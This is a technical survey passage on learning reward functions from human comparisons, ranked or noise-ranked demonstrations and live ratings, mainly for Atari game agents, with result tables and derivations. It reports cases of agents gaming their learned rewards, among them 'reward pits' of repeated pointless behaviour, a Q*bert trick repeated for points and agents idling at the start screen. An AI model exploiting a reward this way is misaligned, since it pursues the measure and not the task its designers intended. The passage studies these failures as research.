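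A few thousand labels are not many for a network that takes images as input, so Ibarz and colleagues took several steps to limit overfitting. They added noise to the images, randomly switched off parts of the network during training, penalised large predicted rewards and held back over a third of the labels to check the fit. The reward model receives only the image, because adding the agent's action did not help.

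Comparisons don't determine the scale of the reward, so every 100,000 steps the procedure normalizes the rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. Ibarz and colleagues chose 0.05 by experiment and found that stable training depended on it. The scale also affects how much influence the demonstrations have. With a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of 0.05 per step adds up to a value of $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$, so a margin of 1 makes a difference, but it would hardly matter if the rewards were 20 times larger. Shifting the mean to zero is harmless because the agent experiences the game as one continuous episode.

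Adding labels on pairs of demonstration clips did not change the results, and pretraining the image layers on photographs helped only slightly, in a few games. Sharing layers between the policy and the reward model made training unstable.

### Results on nine games

The table gives average scores. The three columns for learned rewards all use oracle labels, 5,500 for Christiano and colleagues' agent and 6,800 for Ibarz and colleagues' agents. Ibarz and colleagues show their imitation results only in a chart, so the imitation column gives the scores of Hester and colleagues' cloned agents, which learned from the same recordings.

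| Game | Imitation | Comparisons only (Christiano and colleagues) | Comparisons only (Ibarz and colleagues) | Comparisons, demonstrations and automatic labels | DQfD with the real score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 366 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 3.5 | 20 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 135 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 5,903 | – | – | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 576 | – | – | 3,000 | 4,640 |
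| Pong | −20 | 20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 43,048 | – | – | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 5,134 | 13,000 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 196 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

**Comparisons against imitation.** Ibarz and colleagues give three counts of the games in which comparisons and demonstrations together beat imitation. The abstract gives seven. The results section gives eight at best, all except Private Eye, and six in which this held in every condition. The seven seems to be the count for the smallest schedule, since the discussion ties it to "about 1000 comparisons".

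In Private Eye, comparisons seriously worsened a policy that had started as a good imitation. Rewards there are so rare that most pairs of clips are ties, which give little information about what to do. Automatic labels reversed this decline and brought the score to 52,000, above the 43,048 of Hester and colleagues' cloned agent, although the two figures come from different papers.

Demonstrations made a large difference in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. Without them, the agent made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, and extra labels did not help in Hero. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and the fewest labels outscored one with no demonstrations and six times as many labels. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically one playthrough, was enough for a significant improvement, and half worked about as well as all of them. In most of the other games,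 demonstrations made no significant difference, but in Enduro they lowered the score because the demonstrator played poorly.

Adding demonstrations also typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that people label 750 pairs of clips an hour, so the full labeling schedule takes about nine hours.

Automatic labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the three games that are hardest to explore. They made no significant difference elsewhere, except in Breakout, where they favoured the tester's mediocre play and lowered the score.

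**Superhuman play.** The agents beat the tester in Pong and Enduro, which imitation alone could not have done. In Pong they averaged 19, while the tester's best result was a draw. In Enduro, the agent trained with automatic labels averaged about 1,200, while the tester's best score was 803. "Superhuman" here means better than one tester, who was weak at both games.

The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm can matter as much as the labels. Christiano and colleagues' agent and Ibarz and colleagues' DQN-type agent had similar reward models and numbers of labels. Christiano and colleagues' agent scored over three times as much as the DQN-type agent in Beam Rider, but it scored nothing in Enduro, where the DQN-type agent scored 1,600. A low score therefore does not by itself show that the comparisons failed to convey the task.

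It is hard to learn from comparisons how much better one outcome is than another. A 10-point clip gets the same label when it loses to an 11-point clip as when it loses to a 100-point clip. The reward model can learn the difference between the 11-point and 100-point clips only if other pairs happen to link them, for example by comparing the 11-point clip with a 50-point one. This is one reason for the low Seaquest scores, since bringing a full load of divers to the surface earns far more points than shooting an enemy.

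### Human labels and reward pits

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiment with human annotators, using comparisons and demonstrations but no automatic labels. In most games, human labels worked about as well as the oracle's, but they worked better in Beam Rider and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Some of the gap comes from human labelling mistakes. When Ibarz and colleagues added errors to the oracle's labels at the human rate of 5% to 10%, performance hardly fell in most games, but it did fall in Montezuma's Revenge. Less frequent labelling may also have contributed, because people labelled clips about every 12 rounds and the oracle did so after every round. With human labels, the reward model therefore took longer to adjust to changes in the agent's behaviour.

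Another cause is that annotators tried to guide the agent. They tended to prefer clips in which it seemed to be exploring in a particular direction, such as towards an unvisited part of the room. This is known as reward shaping. It created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating the same pointless behaviour, even though shaping should help in games where real rewards are rare.

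This could happen if, for example, the reward model learns to give 1 for a step towards a ladder and 0 for a step away from it. An agent that steps back and forth then gets 1 every two steps indefinitely, while one that climbs the ladder stops getting reward. If a step away gave -1 instead, the rewards for stepping back and forth would cancel. AIRL's shaping terms cancel over any such loop (apart from discounting), but people judging separate clips have no reason to make their preferences cancel.

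In their Enduro experiment, Christiano and colleagues told people to reward passing cars and penalise being passed, so an agent could gain little by falling back and passing the same cars again. This difference in instructions may explain why human shaping helped in Enduro and hurt in the other game.

### Choosing which clips to compare

Christiano and colleagues tried to reduce the number of labels needed by choosing which clips to compare. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the labels, drew ten candidate pairs for every pair they showed to a person, and kept the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues found that it gave no improvement and slowed down updates to the reward model, so they chose clips uniformly at random.

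Zhou and Biyik provide evidence that the way of measuring disagreement matters. Let $p_1, \dots, p_M$ be the probabilities that $M$ reward models assign to a person preferring clip 1, $\bar p$ their average, and $H$ the entropy in bits. The expected information gain from asking is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Suppose two models predict 0.3 and 0.7 for one pair of clips, and 0.6 and 1 for another. The variance of the predictions is the same for both pairs, but the information gain is 0.119 bits for the first and 0.236 for the second. Comparing the second pair is more informative because the answer could prove the model that predicted 1 wrong.

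Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of representing uncertainty about the reward. Information gain was the only rule for selecting queries that did at least as well as random selection with all five representations. With an ensemble of five networks, it did much better than random selection.

Their own method, PreferenceEKF, avoids training several networks. It uses an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of an unknown quantity and its uncertainty, and corrects both after every measurement. Here the unknown quantity is the network's weights, and each label is a measurement. Tracking the uncertainty of every weight would take too much computation, so PreferenceEKF lets the weights vary in only 200 directions, which it finds by training briefly on eight labels. It can then draw 100 plausible reward models from the estimate and choose the next question by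 information gain.

With 60 further labels on tasks with numerical inputs, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out labels at least as well as the four other methods and ran about five times as fast as the ensemble. However, its advantage over random choice was not statistically significant.

The method had to be changed for images, because the computation for each update grows with the cube of the number of inputs, and a ten-frame clip has 211,680 inputs. Zhou and Biyik fine-tuned a pretrained image network on 150 labels, then used it to reduce each clip to 512 numbers. With this change, PreferenceEKF performed about as well as the ensemble on three tasks with oracle labels. Choosing queries seemed to help overall, but the benefit varied by task.

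The case for choosing queries rather than sampling them at random is still weak. When Zhou and Biyik used crowdsourced labels on tasks with numerical inputs, choosing queries did not help any of the methods. Rewards that predicted the labels better did not lead to better policies either. Random selection therefore remains a reasonable default for images.

### Turning live ratings into comparisons

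Another way to save effort is to collect feedback while a person watches the agent learn. The person moves a control between −1 and 1 to rate what the agent is doing, so they spend no extra time comparing clips. But people give high ratings to any sensible exploration at first and expect results later, so the same behaviour gets different ratings at different times.

*Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) converts the ratings into comparisons. It takes ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds, and assumes that the person's standard stays the same for that long. Each pair of these ratings becomes a preference label, which gives 45 labels. If two ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, the label is a tie. The 45 labels contain less information than 45 separate judgments because they all come from the same ten ratings.

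The test data came from 50 people, who each rated an agent for five or ten minutes in three games with image observations: Bowling, Find Treasure and a one-on-one version of hide and seek. The reward model then replaced the person, and the agent continued to train for 15 or 50 minutes. With ratings from the 15 people who had scored highest on cognitive tests, comparisons worked better in all three games than GUIDE, an earlier method that trains a network to predict the ratings directly. With ratings from all 50 people, comparisons worked slightly worse than GUIDE in Find Treasure.

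A second version has the 50 reward models vote on each pair of clips and uses the average vote as the label. This gave the best results for both groups of people. In Find Treasure and hide and seek, it beat a detailed reward that experts had written by hand. Voting also worked better than pooling everyone's data into one reward model, except in Bowling.

These agents also received an occasional reward from the game while people were rating them, so they did not learn the task from ratings alone. Ji and Chen did not compare their method with ordinary clip comparisons, so it is unclear how much quality is lost by using the faster live ratings.

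### Combining comparisons with other knowledge

Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations mainly to train the policy. A more direct approach is to learn a reward from the demonstrations and then fine-tune it on comparisons, but changing the training objective can damage what the network has learned. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, found that a reward fine-tuned this way led to a success rate of only 20% on a simulated robot button-pressing task.

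Their solution is to leave the existing reward alone and learn a correction to it:

$$\hat r(o,a) = r_0(o,a) + r'(o,a,r_0(o,a))$$

Here $r_0$ is the prior reward and $r'$ is a correction network that is trained on comparisons and can add or subtract at most 1. The prior can be a rough rule written by a person, code written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations with AIRL. In the button task, the success rate had stalled at 20% with the imitation reward but reached 100% when that reward served as the prior. Because the correction network also receives the prior's value as input, it can learn to reverse a prior that rewards the wrong behavior.

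The prior also reduces the number of labels needed. When Cao and colleagues cut the labels in the button task from 50 to 5 per round, the success rate of PEBBLE, the standard method they built on, fell below 60%. With a hand-written or language-model prior, the rate stayed at 85% or above. The imitation prior was less reliable with so few labels, because the demonstrations covered only part of what the robot might do.

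On two robot tasks with image observations, the imitation prior worked best and came close to training on the true reward. Part of its advantage probably comes from the policy reusing the image network that AIRL had trained on 100 demonstrations. An oracle provided the labels in these tests. In a separate task, five volunteers gave 400 labels, and the prior helped there too. However, the volunteers saw the total reward of each clip as a guide, so their judgments were not independent of it.

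*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) presents LEOPARD, a method that avoids the change of objective by putting demonstrations and comparisons into one loss. LEOPARD treats all feedback as statements that some trajectories are better than others. A preference label orders two clips. A good demonstration ranks above everything the agent has done, and a failed one ranks below it. If someone has ranked the demonstrations, LEOPARD also uses that order.

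For each trajectory $\tau_i$, the model gives the probability that a person would choose it from a set containing $\tau_i$ and everything ranked below it:

$$P(\tau_i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_i)} + \sum_{\tau_k < \tau_i} e^{\beta R(\tau_k)}}$$

$R$ is the total learned reward, and $\beta$ describes how reliable the feedback is. The loss is the sum of $-\log P(\tau_i)$ over all trajectories and pieces of feedback, plus a term that penalizes abrupt changes in reward along a trajectory. With only two clips and $\beta = 1$, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

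Suppose demonstration A ranks above demonstration B, both rank above two of the agent's trajectories, and the four total rewards are 3, 2, 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the probability for A is $e^3/(e^3+e^2+e+1) = 0.644$, and the probability for B is $e^2/(e^2+e+1) = 0.665$. The agent's trajectories have nothing ranked below them, so they add nothing to the loss, which is $-\log 0.644 - \log 0.665 = 0.848$ before the smoothing term. A loss below $\log 2 = 0.693$ would guarantee that the reward agrees with every ranking, but the reward here agrees with all of them at a higher loss.

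LEOPARD ranks demonstrations above the agent's own behavior, as do the automatic labels of Ibarz and colleagues. Those labels compare demonstrations only with the agent's earliest play, but LEOPARD keeps applying the ranking as the agent improves, so it becomes wrong once the agent outperforms the demonstrator. Comparisons between the agent's own clips could still reward further improvement, but they would then conflict with the demonstration rankings.

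In tests on four simulated tasks, LEOPARD clearly outperformed two alternatives that also use both demonstrations and comparisons. One learned a reward from demonstrations and then fine-tuned it on comparisons, and the other was an adversarial method. Mixing types of feedback did not always help. Good demonstrations alone gave the best results in two tasks, demonstrations with comparisons in the third, and a mixture of all feedback types in the fourth.

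All the feedback in these tests was synthetic, and none of the four tasks used images. The agents controlled simulated bodies and a lunar lander from numerical measurements, or moved around a small grid. The paper leaves video games, among other tasks, for future work, so these experiments don't show whether a single loss would have helped in the Atari games where demonstrations and comparisons conflict.

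## Learning a reward from ranked demonstrations

With T-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced in 2019, a person does all the judging before the agent starts training, instead of comparing clips throughout. The person orders a few recorded games from worst to best, a network learns a reward that fits this order, and the agent trains on that reward. The recordings don't need to include actions. They also don't need to show good play, because the reward is meant to extrapolate, ranking games correctly even when they are better than every recording.

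### How T-REX works

1. Someone ranks 12 games. This gives $12 \times 11 / 2 = 66$ pairs in which one game is known to be better.
2. A program repeatedly picks one of these pairs and cuts a clip from each game. Both clips have the same length, between 50 and 100 observations, or roughly three to seven seconds of play. The clip from the better game must start no earlier in its game than the other clip does. This step produces 6,000 pairs of clips.
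3. A network with four convolutional layers and a further layer of 64 units learns to assign a reward to each stack of four frames. It trains with the Bradley–Terry loss, which treats the clip from the better game as the preferred one.
4. The network's output $r$ passes through a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-r})$, which turns every reward into a number between 0 and 1.
5. A policy trains on these rewards with PPO for 50 million frames, or nearly ten days of play at normal speed.

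Sixty-six pairs of games would be too few examples for a network with image inputs, so T-REX trains on clips from the games. Some labels are wrong because each clip gets its label from the whole game, even if the better player missed the ball in that clip.

The rule about starting times worked better than choosing clips at random. Brown and colleagues suggest that it helps because it avoids comparing the end of a poor game with the start of a good one, when the good player may not have achieved anything yet. They also suggest that it encourages a reward that rises as the player makes progress.

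However, the rule also makes elapsed time a good predictor of the label, so masking the progress displays matters. In Breakout, the shrinking wall still shows how much time has passed, but this is harmless because breaking bricks is the goal.

The sigmoid keeps the rewards on a scale that suits the reinforcement learning algorithm, but it can change which behaviour the agent prefers. Suppose one clip has two observations with rewards of 4 and 0, and another has two with rewards of 1.5 each. The network ranks the first clip higher, with a total of 4 against 3. Applying the sigmoid to each reward changes the totals to 1.48 and 1.64, so the agent would prefer the second. The sigmoid also makes every reward positive, which favours staying alive.

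With short clips, the agent scored no points in Enduro, probably because a few seconds of a good race look much like a few seconds of a poor one. The difference only shows in how many cars the player passes over a longer period. Brown and colleagues therefore compared whole games. To make these manageable, they dropped up to five frames from the start of each game and kept every third, fourth, fifth or sixth frame after that. They chose both numbers at random each time, which turned the 66 pairs into 2,000 different training examples.

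### Where the reward extrapolated

The table compares T-REX with its demonstrations, which came from partly trained agents. The last column shows how well the learned reward matched the true score on games better than any demonstration.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX | Match on better games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | Good |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221.3 | Good |
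| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 586.8 | Good |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 | Weak |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2.0 | Weak |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,345.8 | Weak |
| Seaquest | 373.3 | 600 | 747.3 | Good |
| Space Invaders | 332.9 | 600 | 1,032.5 | Good |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games, and in four of them its score was more than twice as high. It also did better than two imitation methods, behavioural cloning from observation and GAIL, in seven games.

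The five games with a good match provide the main evidence for extrapolation. In Space Invaders, for example, the network gave its highest reward to a screen with all the aliens destroyed and the protective barriers intact, although no demonstrator had ever destroyed all the aliens.

The other three games show that the score alone is not a reliable test of the reward. The agent did extremely well in Q\*bert despite a poor reward, because it found a trick it could repeat for points. In Pong, the reward favoured long games that neither side clearly won. The rule about starting times may have contributed, since it favours whatever appears late in a game. The reward was no use at all in Hero, where the player must find a way through a maze, blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies.

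Beating the demonstrator also doesn't always mean scoring well. T-REX scored 747 points in Seaquest, 25% more than the best demonstration, but DQfD reached 12,400 when it learned from the real score.

*TROFI* (2025) applies T-REX where the agent cannot interact with the environment. It ranks some of the trajectories in a fixed dataset, trains a reward on them and uses that reward to label every step in the dataset. An offline algorithm, which learns only from existing data, can then train a policy on the labelled dataset.

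### Ranking by noise

T-REX needs demonstrations of varying quality and a way to rank them. One option is to record an agent while it learns and assume that later attempts are better. Brown and colleagues tried this on simulated robots with numerical inputs and got results mostly comparable to those with true rankings. But people often have only a few recordings of similar quality.

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, solve this problem by making worse demonstrations from the ones they have. Their method, D-REX, works as follows on Atari:

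1. Train a policy by behavioural cloning on ten unranked demonstrations. Unlike T-REX, this requires the demonstrator's actions.
2. Let the clone play 20 games at each of five noise levels: 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. At noise level $\varepsilon$, the agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise follows the clone.
3. Rank the 100 games by noise level, with less noise counting as better. Games with the same noise level count as equal.
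4. Cut 40,000 pairs of clips from the ranked games, train a reward network on them and train a policy on the reward, much as in T-REX.

Five noise levels form ten pairs, and each pair of levels gives $20 \times 20 = 400$ pairs of games. The ranking therefore contains 4,000 strictly ordered pairs of games without anyone having to judge them.

Suppose a game has four valid actions. At a noise level of 0.5, the agent takes the clone's chosen action with probability $0.5 + 0.5/4 = 0.625$ and each of the others with probability 0.125. At a noise level of 1, it plays completely at random.

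The lowest noise level is 0.02 because a clone with none often got stuck. In Breakout, for instance, the player has to press a button to launch a new ball, and a clone that never presses it will wait forever.

The researchers also added four recordings in which the agent does nothing and ranked them last. Without these, the learned reward function often gave agents a small reward for staying alive, and some sat at the start screen collecting it. This assumes that doing nothing is bad, which is true in these games but not in every task.

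### D-REX's scores

The demonstrations again came from partly trained agents, though not the ones used for T-REX, so the two methods' scores are not directly comparable. The last column shows a simple check in which an agent received a reward of 1 for every step it survived.

| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | Clone | D-REX | Reward for survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 1,268.6 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
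| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 29.8 | 94.7 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 83.4 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | 8.6 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 1,013.8 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 530 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 426.5 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in every game except Pong, where it scored −9.5. The demonstrator averaged 3.7 in Pong and the clone scored 8.6, so training on the learned reward produced a much worse policy than cloning did.

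The successes were fairly consistent across episodes played by the same agent. In five of the seven games, D-REX's worst score in 20 test episodes still beat the best demonstration. However, Brown, Goo and Niekum trained three agents per game and reported only the best one, so these figures don't show how reliable the training is.

In Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, an agent rewarded only for staying alive also beat the best demonstration. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence that the learned reward captured something about the task. In both games an agent can stay alive by doing nothing, and agents trained on the survival reward scored 0 and 1.

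The reported average gain of 39% over the best demonstration, which leaves out Q\*bert, is not very informative. It combines a 226% gain in Beam Rider with a 168% loss in Pong, where percentages mean little because scores can be negative.

### A condition for beating the demonstrator

The T-REX experiments came without a theory of when the method should work. Brown, Goo and Niekum offer one, based on rewards that are linear in a set of features:

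$$\hat R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a list of features of the state and $w$ is a list of weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. The true reward equals $\hat R(s)$ plus an error, and $e_{\max}$ is the largest size of that error in any state. Let $J$ be the expected discounted return under the true reward. The learned policy is then guaranteed to beat the demonstrator if

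$$J(\text{best policy}) - J(\text{demonstrator}) > d + \frac{2e_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $d$ measures how differently the learned policy and the best policy behave. To compute it, add up each feature over an episode, with discounting, for both policies, and take the largest difference for any one feature.

The proof bounds how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. Differences in behaviour contribute at most $d$, and errors in the reward contribute at most $2e_{\max}$ per step, or $2e_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ over an episode. If the demonstrator falls short of the best policy by more than the sum of these two bounds, the learned policy must be better than the demonstrator.

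With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last term is $200\,e_{\max}$. Suppose the true reward lies between 0 and 1, so no policy can have a return above 100. A reward error of 0.1 in a single state raises the required gap by 20, and an error of 0.5 makes the condition impossible to satisfy. An image network will probably make an error that large on some screen, possibly one the agent never sees.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so T-REX and D-REX can succeed without meeting it. Checking it requires knowing the true reward and the best policy. It is mainly useful for showing that a weak demonstrator is easier to beat. The condition does not involve rankings, so the case for using them depends on whether they make the learned reward more accurate.

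Assuming that the reward is linear in the features is mild, because the last layer of a reward network is linear in the previous layer's outputs. The stronger assumption is that the features contain everything the reward depends on. In Seaquest, for example, the diver count is masked in the network's input, so the network will struggle to tell a valuable trip to the surface from an ordinary one, whatever its weights.

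### How much a ranking narrows down the reward

Rankings can provide information about outcomes that an expert never chooses. Suppose an agent has three actions, which lead to a good state, a mediocre one and a terrible one, and the expert always chooses the good state. A reward of 1 for the good state and 0 for the other two fits the expert's choices perfectly. But if the environment changes and the good state is no longer available, this reward gives the agent no reason to choose the mediocre state over the terrible one. A ranking that places the mediocre state above the terrible one rules out this reward.

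With linear rewards, every comparison has a geometric meaning. If $\Phi_i$ and $\Phi_j$ are the discounted feature totals of two trajectories and the second is better, the weights must satisfy

$$w \cdot (\Phi_j - \Phi_i) > 0$$

This inequality restricts the weights to a half-space, the region on one side of a plane through the origin. Brown, Goo and Niekum measure the ambiguity of the reward by the volume of the weights that satisfy all the comparisons. They prove that a complete ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing only the best policy, since the ranking includes every comparison with the best policy and adds others. T-REX and D-REX rank only a few mediocre games, so the result does not apply to them.

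Another result concerns how quickly the ambiguity shrinks. If every comparison removes half of the remaining candidates, $k$ comparisons leave a fraction $1/2^k$. To remove $x$ per cent, it is therefore enough to have

$$k = \log_2 \frac{1}{1 - x/100}$$

For 99%, this gives $\log_2 100 = 6.64$, or seven comparisons.

The proof assumes that the comparisons are random and, to simplify the calculation, that each one removes half of the remaining wrong rewards. Even random comparisons do not halve them exactly. With two features, the possible directions of $w$ form a circle. A comparison removes a candidate only if its dividing line falls between the candidate and the true weights, which is unlikely when the two are close. Averaged over the circle, $k$ random comparisons leave $1/(k+1)$ of the candidates, so seven comparisons leave 12.5%, and removing 99% takes 99 comparisons.

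With many features, about seven random comparisons remove 99% of the volume of candidate weights, because most candidates are nearly at right angles to the true weights and each comparison removes about half of them. But with 64 features, the size of the last hidden layer in T-REX's network, the average candidate remaining after seven comparisons is still about 86 degrees from the true weights, compared with 90 degrees for a random guess.

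The comparisons in T-REX and D-REX are not random either. In a ranking of 12 games, the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55, because adding the inequalities for A over B and B over C gives the inequality for A over C. D-REX's 4,000 pairs all compare a less noisy version of the same clone with a noisier one, so many probably rule out the same rewards. With two features, a second comparison whose direction differs from the first by 10 degrees removes only 6% of the remaining candidate rewards.

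The Atari results also suggest that the formula overestimates how much comparisons narrow down the candidates. It predicts that even 11 comparisons rule out all but one in every 2,048 candidates, yet T-REX's rewards for Pong, Q\*bert and Hero extrapolated poorly. Bayesian REX, a later extension of T-REX, accounts for the remaining ambiguity by keeping many plausible rewards instead of choosing one.

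### Does play get worse with noise?

D-REX's rankings are correct only if noise makes the clone play worse. Suppose the clone chooses the best action with probability $\beta$ and the game has a large number of actions, so that a random one is almost always wrong. The fraction of wrong actions is then

$$1 - \beta(1-\varepsilon)$$

With $\beta = 0.8$, the fraction is 20% without noise, 40% at a noise level of 0.25 and 60% at 0.5. With fewer actions, it still rises as long as the clone does better than choosing at random.

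However, the number of wrong actions does not determine the score, because some mistakes lose a life and others do no harm. The derivation also assumes one best action per state and the same value of $\beta$ everywhere. Brown, Goo and Niekum also adapt the classical bound on compounding errors to show that the maximum possible loss grows with noise, but this does not prove that the actual loss grows.

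Brown, Goo and Niekum averaged 20 runs per noise level in seven Atari games and found that scores fell almost steadily as noise increased. Individual runs can still be ranked in the wrong order, but T-REX tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs in tests on a simulated hopping robot.

The reward network can learn the wrong reward even when the ranking is correct. Noise disrupts everything the clone does consistently, including its bad habits. If the demonstrator always stays in one corner of the screen for no good reason, noisier games will contain less of this behaviour, and the network may learn that the corner is valuable. The method can separate the demonstrator's play from random play, but it has no examples of better play.

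Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and ignores the distances between them. Suppose three games have total rewards $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, from least to most noise. With $r_1$ and $r_3$ held fixed, the loss is smallest when the two gaps are equal:

$$r_2 = \frac{r_1 + r_3}{2}$$

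The middle game therefore gets the same reward whether its noise level is 1% or 50%, as long as the other two have 0% and 100%. In practice, the effect is probably weaker for images. The result assumes the three totals can take any value, but a network tends to give similar rewards to similar screens, and a game with 1% noise looks almost exactly like one with none.

Chen and colleagues measured how scores fall with noise in five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, using well-trained agents instead of clones. The curves were all S-shaped, but their exact shape differed between tasks. An S-curve with four adjustable parameters explained 99.6% of the variation on average, compared with 81.2% under the assumption they attribute to D-REX. This comparison is weaker evidence for Atari, where they measured only five noise levels, because a four-parameter curve can usually fit five points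 closely.

Self-supervised reward regression (SSRR) starts by running AIRL on the demonstrations to get a rough policy and reward. It then adds different amounts of noise to the policy, uses the rough reward to estimate how performance falls as noise increases, and fits an S-curve to the estimates. Finally, it trains a new reward network so that each trajectory's total reward matches the curve's value at that trajectory's noise level.

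On three simulated robots, policies trained with SSRR scored 76% to 110% higher than those trained with D-REX. The comparison did not include images. AIRL is a weak starting point for learning from images, since Tucker and colleagues' basic image version of it never beat random play in an Atari game.

The exact curve may not matter much. *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis by Cui and colleagues, which found that SSRR's extrapolation came mainly from training the reward to decrease as noise increases.

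Li, Pan and colleagues keep D-REX's ranking but also use the distance between the noisy policies as a rough guide to how much their returns differ. Their reward network is a transformer that processes a whole clip at once, so the reward for one step can depend on the steps around it. They report improvements over earlier methods on Atari and simulated robots. Their use of distance calls for caution because, as the S-shaped curves show, equal steps in noise do not lead to equal steps in score.

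Noise rankings can also be used to initialize preference learning. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) runs the noisy clone inside a learned model of the environment, so it needs no further interaction with the real environment. It compares runs that begin in the same state, which removes one source of error. It also ranks the original demonstrations above all of the clone's runs.

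### Long tasks and lost progress

Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025), in *SPLASH!*, argue that the way T-REX and D-REX choose clips doesn't suit long tasks. Two clips from a long game may show different parts of the task, such as finding a key and fighting an enemy, so it is unclear what comparing them means. They suggest this is one reason T-REX fails in Hero and Montezuma's Revenge.

They also object to the rule that the clip from the better game never starts earlier than the clip from the worse one. Under this rule, the opening of a game gets the lowest reward, and the reward cannot fall below that level later. This is wrong for games in which a player can fall behind. If two games both end in defeat, the rule can teach the network to prefer the final moments of the slightly better game to the opening of the other, when the player had not yet lost anything.

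The SPLASH method compares whole games and keeps only one of every 40 steps. It still ranks games by noise but discards every pair in which the game ranked higher had a lower score or a worse outcome. An additional loss term makes the reward at the end of a game higher than at the start if the team won, and lower if it lost.

Crowley and colleagues tested SPLASH on a simulated game of capture the flag between teams of boats. The learned reward rose when the team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while D-REX's reward was noisy and did not clearly reflect either event. However, SPLASH checks its rankings against the game score, which would be impossible in an experiment where the score is hidden. The inputs were also numerical rather than images, and the researchers have not yet trained a policy on the learned reward.

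### Using several imperfect demonstrators without a ranking

Rankings help little when demonstrators are equally good overall but skilled at different parts of a task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ranking with an upper limit on how far each demonstrator's return falls below the best possible return. The method keeps the rewards that satisfy all of these limits.

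This theory gives a more realistic account of when new data help than the assumption that every comparison removes half of the candidate rewards. A new demonstrator narrows the set of candidates only if at least one remaining reward would make that demonstrator worse than their stated limit. One way to guarantee this is to add a demonstrator who has a low enough limit and spends enough time in situations the others never reached.

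Kim and colleagues also prove that ranking methods can fail even with informative data. They construct datasets that determine the right rewards to any desired precision when the limits are known. On these datasets, a T-REX-style method's error always stays above some fixed minimum or equal to it. The proof does not show that such datasets are common.

In one experiment, agents had to cross a grid with 20 portals, and each demonstrator knew how to use only one of them. Kim and colleagues measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that rewards whatever demonstrators often do, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550. Kim and colleagues' method has not been tested on images, and someone has to supply or tune the limits.

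In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) estimate skill from the data instead. They treat each demonstrator's data as a mixture of good and bad actions in unknown proportions. They train a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action, then use its predictions to help estimate the proportions and the probability that an action is good. The method needs at least one expert judgment to identify which of the two kinds of action is good.

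The estimated probabilities then serve as a reward. Unlike T-REX and D-REX, which fix the reward before policy training starts, this method keeps updating the reward using the agent's own behavior. This should make the reward more reliable in situations the demonstrators never reached. The experiments so far cover simulated control tasks, not video games.

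## Using video progress and pretrained vision models as rewards

T-REX needs someone to rank the recordings, and D-REX needs the demonstrator's actions so that it can generate worse demonstrations. Learning from a video of someone doing the task well requires neither, because successive frames show progress on the task. An agent can earn reward for progressing in the same way. More recent work replaces the human judge with a network pretrained on images and text.

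### Checkpoints from YouTube videos

The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge is about 100 steps from the start. With 18 possible actions per step, there are more than $10^{125}$ sequences of that length, so random play almost never finds it. In *Playing hard exploration games by watching YouTube*, Aytar, Pfaff and colleagues (2018) used videos of people playing to guide the agent to this reward, and did the same for Pitfall and Private Eye. The videos were three to ten minutes long. They differed from the emulator's images in size, resolution and colour, and some had text or avatars over the picture.

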